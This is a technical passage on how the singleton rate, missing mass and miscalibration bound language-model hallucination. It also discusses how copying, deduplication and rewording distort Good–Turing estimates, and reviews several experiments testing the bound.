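| Questions answered in training | Questions never answered in training | δ | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | a random date | 0 | 19.9% |
| always right | "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0 |
| always right | one date, with complete certainty | 0.2 | 19.9% |
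| right 75% of the time, otherwise a random wrong date | "I don't know" | 0 | 20% |

Users would want the second model. It never hallucinates, but it abstains on 20% of questions although the people who wrote its training data never abstained, and δ measures this mismatch. The third has almost the same δ but hallucinates as much as the first. The fourth abstains just as the second does, but its δ is zero because it is wrong about things it has seen. The bound applies to the total number of errors, including errors about things the model has seen.

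Calibration matters in this theorem only because the model can abstain. If a model has to name a date and the training data never gave the answer, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, whether or not it is calibrated. This is why Kalai and colleagues' separate theorem for multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option has no miscalibration term δ.

δ is also a weaker condition than the miscalibration in the unprompted theorem, which compares the model with the truth in every group of equally probable statements. δ uses only two groups, the accepted responses and the rejected ones. A model can be badly calibrated within either group without increasing δ, and the new bound therefore often subtracts less.

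### Why training tends to make δ small

Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(probability that the model gives to the actual response). Suppose that a model gives its accepted responses a total probability of 0.7, but people give those responses 80% of the time, so δ is 0.1. One simple correction is to multiply the probability of every accepted response by 1 + *t* and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, work out that this changes the loss by

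ln(1 + 0.7*t*) − 0.8 ln(1 + *t*)

At *t* = 0 the slope of this expression is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and in general the size of the slope is δ. Setting *t* to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.009. If δ isn't zero, a small step in one direction or the other lowers the loss, so a model at a minimum must have δ = 0, provided that training can make this adjustment. This is a modest requirement, because the adjustment involves a single number.

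*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for losses that reward reporting true probabilities, such as cross-entropy. If no smooth adjustment to a model's predictions would reduce the loss by much, the model is close to calibrated, and vice versa.

The best correction of this kind lowers the loss by at least 2δ², and sometimes by little more. Correcting a δ of 0.1 may therefore lower the loss by only about 0.02, and correcting a δ of 0.01 by only about 0.0002. By comparison, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9. Training could easily leave a δ of 0.01 in place, but miscalibration that small would hardly change the bound.

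More seriously, this argument uses the loss averaged over the true distribution, but developers can only minimize the loss on the examples they have. A model trained on the same collection until it has memorized everything can match the collection perfectly while its true δ equals the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues point out that an auditor can easily estimate δ by comparing how often real and generated responses pass the threshold. This works only if the model did not train on those real responses. Otherwise, the second model in the table would appear to have a δ of zero.

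Experiments give some reason to expect a small δ for questions like birthdays. Nakkiran and colleagues theorize that a base model should be calibrated if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up giving each answer. They tested this by training small add-ons to make that prediction, and the models whose add-ons did well were also better calibrated. A birthday question needs no intermediate reasoning, so a base model should be able to make this prediction. They also found no relation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly, so there is little reason to think that δ changes as models become more capable. This evidence is indirect because their measure of calibration is related to δ but not the same.

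Kalai and colleagues write that later empirical work by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. In those experiments, deliberate miscalibration reduced hallucination most when the singleton fraction was high. This fits the theorem, since a calibrated model has few hallucinations to remove when the missing mass is low.

### A share of examples

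The singleton rate is a share of training examples, but people often mistake it for a share of distinct facts. The United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*, for example, describes the rate as "the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in training data".

Suppose a collection of 100 examples contains 20 facts that appear once and 10 that appear eight times each. The singleton rate is 20/100, or 20%, while the share of distinct facts that appear once is 20/30, or 67%. Using 67% in the theorem would give a false result. In a collection a million times as large with the same proportions, the matching model is perfectly calibrated and almost certainly hallucinates at most 20.1% of the time.

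The hallucination rate is a share of questions in the same sense, because it counts each question as often as it comes up. A quiz with one question for every living person would give a different, probably much higher, figure because it would include all the people whose birthdays hardly anyone writes about.

### Memorized singletons

The proof adds up the judge's errors only over questions that the training data never answer, so the theorem doesn't predict errors about the facts that appear once. In the collection of 100 million examples, the matching model gets all 20 million singletons right and still satisfies the bound, because the training data never answered about a fifth of the questions it gets. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala described the bound as the share of valid data that wasn't in the model's training data. This description doesn't mention singletons,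 so it avoids suggesting that the errors are about them.

If a model correctly answers questions about every fact that appears once in its training data, that is therefore no evidence against the theorem. If it gets many of them wrong, the cause must be something other than missing data. One possible cause is limited memory, which *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) studies in a setting where the training sample contains every fact and the missing mass is zero. The learner has to tell the facts from a much larger number of false candidates, but can store only a limited amount of information about each fact. As the number of false candidates grows, the rate at which the learner accepts them can't fall to zero if it keeps recognizing a fixed share of the facts. Storing one of 365 equally likely dates takes about 8.5 bits, and a model with less room than that for each person will confuse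 some birthdays even if it has seen them all.

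## Counting facts in real training data

The singleton fraction estimates the missing mass if the documents are independent draws. Much real training text comes from the web, where sites copy each other's pages, and developers then delete many of the copies. Getting a figure for a real model requires counting facts in a real collection, and that count can be badly wrong in either direction.

### Copies, deletions and rewordings

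In this example, ten documents give the birthdays of A, B, A, C, F, B, D, A, F and E. The table shows how three changes affect the estimate, even though the documents in every row give the same six birthdays.

| Collection | Documents | Singletons counted | Singleton fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| A second site mirrors every page | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone deletes all repeats | 6 | 6 | 1 |
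| Every document has its own wording, and a program counts wordings | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The error from a complete mirror is easy to correct if someone knows about the mirror. Counting the facts that appear exactly twice and dividing by half the number of documents gives 3/10 again. Partial copying is harder to notice. Suppose each document has a one in five chance of being copied once. A singleton remains a singleton only if its document isn't copied, and the copies add to the number of documents, so a fraction of 0.3 falls to 0.3 × 0.8/1.2, or 0.2. If half of the documents are copied, it falls to 0.1. Errors in this direction weaken the lower bound but leave it true, so a theorem might guarantee 20% hallucination when it could have guaranteed 30%.

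Deleting duplicates causes the opposite error. Kalai and Vempala cite developers' efforts to remove duplicates as one reason to expect singletons even in web-sized collections, but a singleton created by deletion is no evidence that other facts are missing. If 100 documents are drawn from 100 equally likely facts, each with one fixed wording, removing exact duplicates leaves about 63 documents. All of them are singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 1, while the true value is still about 0.37.

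Deduplication can help or hurt the estimate, depending on why two documents match. If one is a copy of the other, it is not an independent draw, and deleting it brings the collection closer to what the theorem assumes. If two people happened to write the same sentence, deleting one removes evidence that the Good–Turing estimate depends on. Long articles almost never match word for word by chance, so exact deduplication of articles mostly removes copies. Short formulaic entries, such as a name and date of birth in a table, often do match by chance, and a program that has only the text can't distinguish these matches from copies.

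Deduplication may also change the model. Suppose a developer holds out a tenth of a fully deduplicated collection, again with one wording per fact. None of the held-out facts will appear in the other nine tenths, so a model that predicts the held-out part well must treat every fact as new. The singleton fraction of 1 is correct for a stream of documents with all repeats removed, but not for the original stream. A model tuned to the deduplicated stream could state unseen facts more often than people do, and so hallucinate more often than the original missing mass requires. It is unclear how much the partial deduplication used in practice would contribute to this.

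Rewording inflates the singleton count, even in an unaltered collection, if a program counts each wording as a separate fact. The theorem requires counting all wordings of a fact together, so the program has to recognize which wordings state the same fact. Suppose there are 100 equally common facts, each with ten equally common wordings. After 100 draws, the expected singleton fraction is 0.906 if the program counts wordings and 0.370 if it counts facts.

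The higher figure closely estimates the chance that the next document will use an unseen wording (0.905). More than half of the time, however, that document would only reword a known fact, and a model that does the same isn't hallucinating. Programs can also merge facts that should stay separate. In the version with questions, a program that confuses two people with the same name treats their birthdays as two answers to one question, so it counts two fewer singletons.

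Microbial ecologists have a similar problem with false singletons. They identify the bacteria in soil or seawater by reading fragments of DNA, and a single misread letter can make a fragment from a common species look like a new species seen once. If 1% of 100,000 reads contain an error that no other read shares, the errors create 1,000 false singletons and add one percentage point to the estimated missing mass. If the true value were 0.2%, Good's figure for the moths, the estimate would be 1.2%, six times the true value.

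Discarding all the singletons would make the estimate zero. Ecologists can instead estimate the true number of singletons from how many sequences they have seen two, three or four times, because the same error seldom occurs twice. This method might also work for false facts created by typing mistakes and garbled scans, which arise in much the same way. It would work less well for rewordings, because popular wordings recur and distort the higher counts too.

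### The bound without a count

All four collections in the table contain the same six facts, so the missing mass, *p*(*U*), is the same for each. As the proof showed, the bound in terms of *p*(*U*) doesn't need independent draws. A mirror adds documents but no information about which unseen factoids are true. Deduplication removes information about how common the seen facts are, which doesn't help a learner guess the unseen ones. Counting wordings changes the count but doesn't affect the learner. The bound therefore holds after all three changes, but replacing *p*(*U*) with a count no longer works.

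This relies on the regularity assumptions still holding for the altered data. They could fail if an editor's choice of deletions revealed something about the facts left out. Miscalibration is still measured against the original distribution *p*, so a model that has learned from a deduplicated collection to treat all facts as equally common may be far from calibrated, and the bound then guarantees less.

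One could estimate *p*(*U*) without counting singletons by collecting new documents independently and checking how many state a fact that the training collection lacks. If the missing mass is 30%, a sample of 10,000 documents would usually estimate it to within one percentage point. Copies inside the training collection wouldn't affect the result. The check would still need a program that recognizes reworded facts, and recent documents would report events from after the developers assembled the collection. Kalai and Vempala's model excludes such events because it assumes that the world doesn't change.

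### Dependent draws

Copying is one form of dependence between draws. Theorists have studied dependence in Markov chains, where the probabilities for each draw depend on the item before it. In this setting, the missing mass is the total long-run probability of the items that have not appeared. *How good is Good–Turing for Markov samples?* (Chandra, Thangaraj and Rajaraman, 2024) examines how well the usual estimate works for such chains. *Just Wing It* (2024), citing that paper, describes a simple chain on which the estimate fails.

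The chain is "sticky", meaning that at each step it usually repeats the last item and only occasionally moves to another. In the long run all items are equally common. Suppose there are a billion items and the chance of moving is 1%. A million draws then consist of about 10,000 runs, averaging about 100 draws each. At most about 10,000 items have appeared, so the missing mass is around 99.999%. But the expected singleton fraction can't exceed the 1% chance of moving, and it is much lower because only about one run in a hundred has length one. That gives about 100 singletons, or 0.01% of the draws.

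The failure comes from comparing each draw with its immediate neighbours. When leave-one-out removes a draw from the middle of a run, copies remain on both sides, so the draw doesn't look new. The sample is long enough by ordinary standards, because the chain's state depends little on where it was about 200 steps earlier, and a million draws therefore contain thousands of nearly independent stretches. Comparing each draw only with others far enough away avoids the failure, and *Just Wing It* develops a consistent estimator for Markov chains, meaning one whose error vanishes as the sample grows.

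Since the singleton count ignores order, the sticky chain also describes a web on which each original page acquires a random number of copies. Chandra and Thangaraj treat that problem separately in *Missing mass under random duplications* (2024). On the web, though, copies can be anywhere, so leaving out a draw's neighbours won't remove them. One would have to count all pages with a common origin as a single draw, such as every newspaper's printing of the same agency report, and the origin is often unknown.

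Sticky draws make the estimate too low because an item that has just appeared is likely to appear again. Deduplication prevents an item from appearing again, which makes the estimate too high. A real collection has both kinds of dependence, and we have no reason to expect their effects to cancel.

### Film records and biographies

Miao and Kearns avoided these difficulties in their first experiments by building their own distribution of facts. They took film records from the IMDb database and gave each one a random number of copies, drawn from a Pareto distribution in which the chance of getting at least *x* copies is *x*^(−γ). With γ = 1, one record in ten gets ten or more copies, and with γ = 3, only one in a thousand does. They then drew 10,000 training records from the pooled copies with replacement, so the draws were independent and the singleton fraction depended on γ. Bell-shaped and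 Poisson distributions gave too narrow a range of singleton fractions.

They then trained a bigram model on the records, generated 10,000 new ones and checked each against the full list of true records. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton fraction. A bigram model makes up a film by switching between records that share an entry. After naming a director, for example, it may continue with the genre and year of another film by that director. Models that used more of the preceding context memorized more and hallucinated less.

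These results agree with the direction of the theorem but don't test its numerical bound. Miao and Kearns report that the coefficients relating hallucination to the singleton fraction and miscalibration varied considerably between models and data sets, so they use the inequality as a guide instead of checking it case by case.

In another experiment, they took a bigram model trained on 5,000 records and increased the counts for some of the records, as if each had appeared one more time. Doing this for 312 records, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases and raised miscalibration. As they extended it to more records, both measures eventually returned to their starting values. When every record has an extra copy, as in the mirrored web, all the counts double and the model's probabilities stay the same. A new count of the doubled data would find no singletons, yet the model hallucinates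 as often as before.

For the larger experiments, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 different biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. They wrote these out using varied sentence templates and fine-tuned two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2. The singleton fraction of the training sets ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models fine-tuned on sets with fewer singletons learned faster, hallucinated less and had better recall when completing a prompt about a person.

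If the training set has 10,000 examples, the 99.8% at the upper end of this range means that either the pool held far more than 10,000 biographies or the examples were not independent draws from it. As the calculation of the estimate's bias showed, each item adds at most about 0.37/*n* to the expected singleton fraction of *n* independent draws, so 10,000 biographies can produce an expected fraction of at most about 37%, however their probabilities are distributed. A training set that contained nearly every biography once would have a singleton fraction close to 1 even though almost nothing was missing, as after deduplication.

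Even below 37%, missing facts may not be the only cause. When the size of the training set is fixed, fewer singletons generally mean more repetitions of each biography, which makes facts easier for a small network to learn. The improvement in prompted recall suggests that repetition played a role, because the theorem doesn't cover errors on facts that the model has seen. A test that separated the two effects would vary the missing mass while keeping the number of repetitions per seen fact the same.

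The repetition experiments, in which Miao and Kearns showed the model some biographies several extra times, avoid this confusion because the training set stays fixed. In the main example, the set's singleton fraction was 27.65%. The theorem doesn't explain why the timing of the repetition mattered. Late repetition helped T5 but not GPT-2. Early repetition left the final hallucination rate of the T5 models unchanged and reduced that of the GPT-2 models by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages didn't improve any of the four models. The largest reduction Miao and Kearns report is 62%, using 2.5 times the baseline compute.

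On this basis Miao and Kearns question whether developers should always remove duplicates. Their argument is sound but limited, because repetition doesn't reduce the missing mass. It makes the model state some known facts more often than people do, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model might bring these up too often. They chose the repeated examples at random and suspect that repeating singletons would work better, but haven't tested this. Extra copies could also interfere with learning general rules, such as those of arithmetic.

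### New records and new reviews

Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with biographical records of seven entries, drawn with replacement from a list of 10,000. They trained models that generate each entry from the previous one, two, three or four. Every generated record that was absent from the training data was also false, so the innovation rate equalled the hallucination rate. They acknowledge that this might have been expected because the records have so little structure.

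Models using at least three previous entries rarely produced anything new. The missing mass of the training data was the same for every model, but the hallucination rate depended heavily on the model. This is consistent with the theorem, because a model that nearly always repeats its training records is badly miscalibrated if the missing mass is large. A singleton fraction therefore can't predict how often a model will hallucinate without some measure of the model itself.

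Das and Srivastava's second experiment used short customer reviews. They removed capitals and punctuation and kept only reviews of at most 20 words, which left 2,350 different reviews with a vocabulary of 3,722 words. They trained models on sequences of two to seven words and generated new texts. They labelled about 900 of these by hand and also asked four language models to judge the output. The hallucination rate closely followed the share of generated texts that were not in the training data, both in the hand labels and in each model's judgments.

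This experiment is weak evidence about false statements, because the judges decided whether a text could be a review and nobody checked whether its claims were true. A fluent review of an imaginary meal would have passed. Judges would reject nonsense, which is mostly what a model writes when it looks at only one previous word, but Kalai and Vempala's theory doesn't count nonsense as hallucination. The experiment does show that new output from these models was usually bad, even though the theorem's assumptions didn't hold because some unseen texts were acceptable reviews.

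The reviews also show why the innovation rate can be easier to use than the singleton fraction. All 2,350 are different, so counting each distinct review once gives a singleton fraction of 100% by construction. Unlike the innovation rate, that figure gives no information about how many other reviews people might write.

Looking up exact texts counts a reworded review as new, so Das and Srivastava also tried a semantic innovation rate. A program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A generated text counted as new only if its similarity to every training review was below 0.95, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. This rate also followed the judges' verdicts closely. But the method could easily miscount arbitrary facts. "Alexa Wilkins was born on 3 May" and "Alexa Wilkins was born on 4 May" would probably score as very similar, so the program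 might treat an invented birthday as one already in the data. To count such facts, the program has to extract the person and the date and compare them exactly.

### Singletons and scientific discovery

In November 2026 Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether training sets with more singletons lead language models to more discoveries. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the main task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the element names removed, and had to give the material's formula. The training examples came from a materials database as it stood in November 2024. The test used formulas that first appeared in the database's September 2025 version, after the models' original training data ended.

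The researchers built three training sets of 10,000 examples each for every singleton fraction from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. A second round of training added 4,000 examples with written reasoning from Claude Opus 5. They counted a discovery when the model gave exactly the recorded formula. After both rounds, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of the test materials at a singleton fraction of 0, 22.5% at 0.5 and 27.8% at 1. Removing the crystal structure from the input lowered all three figures but left the increase from fraction 0 to fraction 1 almost the same.

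The second task was to propose a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given level of gene activity in three cell types. Discoveries again rose with the singleton fraction for both models. Since DNA sequences don't fall into natural groups, a training sequence counted as a singleton for this task if no other overlapped it by more than 150 letters.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also checked whether the number of different element combinations in the training data could explain the results. They fixed the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of combinations at 5,000. When the singleton fraction was 0, every combination appeared twice. When it was 0.4, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. Discoveries still increased with the singleton fraction, so the number of different combinations can't be the whole explanation.

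However, these fractions probably don't measure missing mass. The experimenters chose the examples to produce each fraction, so a value of 1 doesn't imply that everything was missing, just as it doesn't after deduplication. They also counted combinations of elements instead of formulas. If four different iron oxides each appear once, they count as four occurrences of the combination of iron and oxygen, so none is a singleton.

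The test results raise another difficulty for the missing-mass explanation. At every singleton fraction, 98–99% of the formulas that gpt-oss-20b gave for the newer materials were absent from its training data. A higher fraction therefore hardly changed how often the model gave a new formula, and it made more discoveries because a larger share of its new formulas were correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the newer materials and the older ones used for training. On held-out older materials, the number of new formulas did rise with the singleton fraction.

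Repeating the training data weakened the effect. After three or five passes through the second-round examples, the discovery rate no longer rose with the singleton fraction, but the calibration error did. Uzunoglu and colleagues rightly calculated the fraction before repetition, because extra passes supply no new facts. The result fits a bound that subtracts miscalibration, but they measured calibration by comparing a model's confidence in its answers with its accuracy, which is not the definition the theorem uses.

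### The pretraining data of frontier models

None of the papers that derive, extend or test the hallucination bound reports a singleton fraction for the pretraining data of a frontier model. Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all posts about people's lunches might appear exactly once is hypothetical, as is the 20% figure for birthdays. Das and Srivastava worked with small models because the training data of commercial models are rarely available. Uzunoglu and colleagues leave it to future work to follow the singleton fraction from pretraining through the later stages of training.

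Even with access to the data, someone would have to choose a kind of fact, extract every statement of it, match different wordings and group pages that copied one another. The accuracy needed depends on the true singleton fraction. If 2% of the extracted birthdays contain errors that appear nowhere else, they add about two percentage points to the measured fraction. This would matter little if the true fraction were 20%. For the capitals of countries, where the true fraction should be near zero, the same error rate would mean that nearly all the apparent singletons were mistakes.

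A developer could start with a narrow category, such as dates of birth in obituaries, and compare the singleton fraction with the share of new obituaries whose dates are missing from the collection. If the two agreed, copying and extraction errors would probably not be a serious problem for that category. If they differed, the share from new obituaries would be the better estimate, provided the program could match people reliably.

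### Singletons among a model's answers

Researchers also apply Good–Turing estimation to a model's own output. They ask the same question several times and divide the number of answers that appear exactly once by the number of attempts. This estimates the chance that the model's next answer will be one it hasn't yet given. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so the estimate is 1. It would be 0 if the model had given the same wrong date every time. The estimate can reveal that a model is guessing, but it doesn't directly identify which facts are missing from the training data.

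Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, use this second kind of missing mass to build lists of answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Each additional query tends to reveal less than the one before, so their method stops querying the model when the expected reduction in missing mass becomes too small. If the correct answer may still be one the model hasn't given, the list includes an extra entry for "everything else". Noorani and colleagues first derive the method for a model that gives each answer as often as it is correct, then adapt it to real models, which don't do this.

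For systems that generate candidate discoveries, Avestimehr and colleagues point out that the estimate measures only the variety within one batch of output. The estimate is high for a model that keeps producing different false conjectures, even though it discovers nothing. It can also be high when a batch is full of different results that the system already found in earlier batches. A developer therefore can't use the estimate to judge how likely the model is to produce a valid result that it has never found before.
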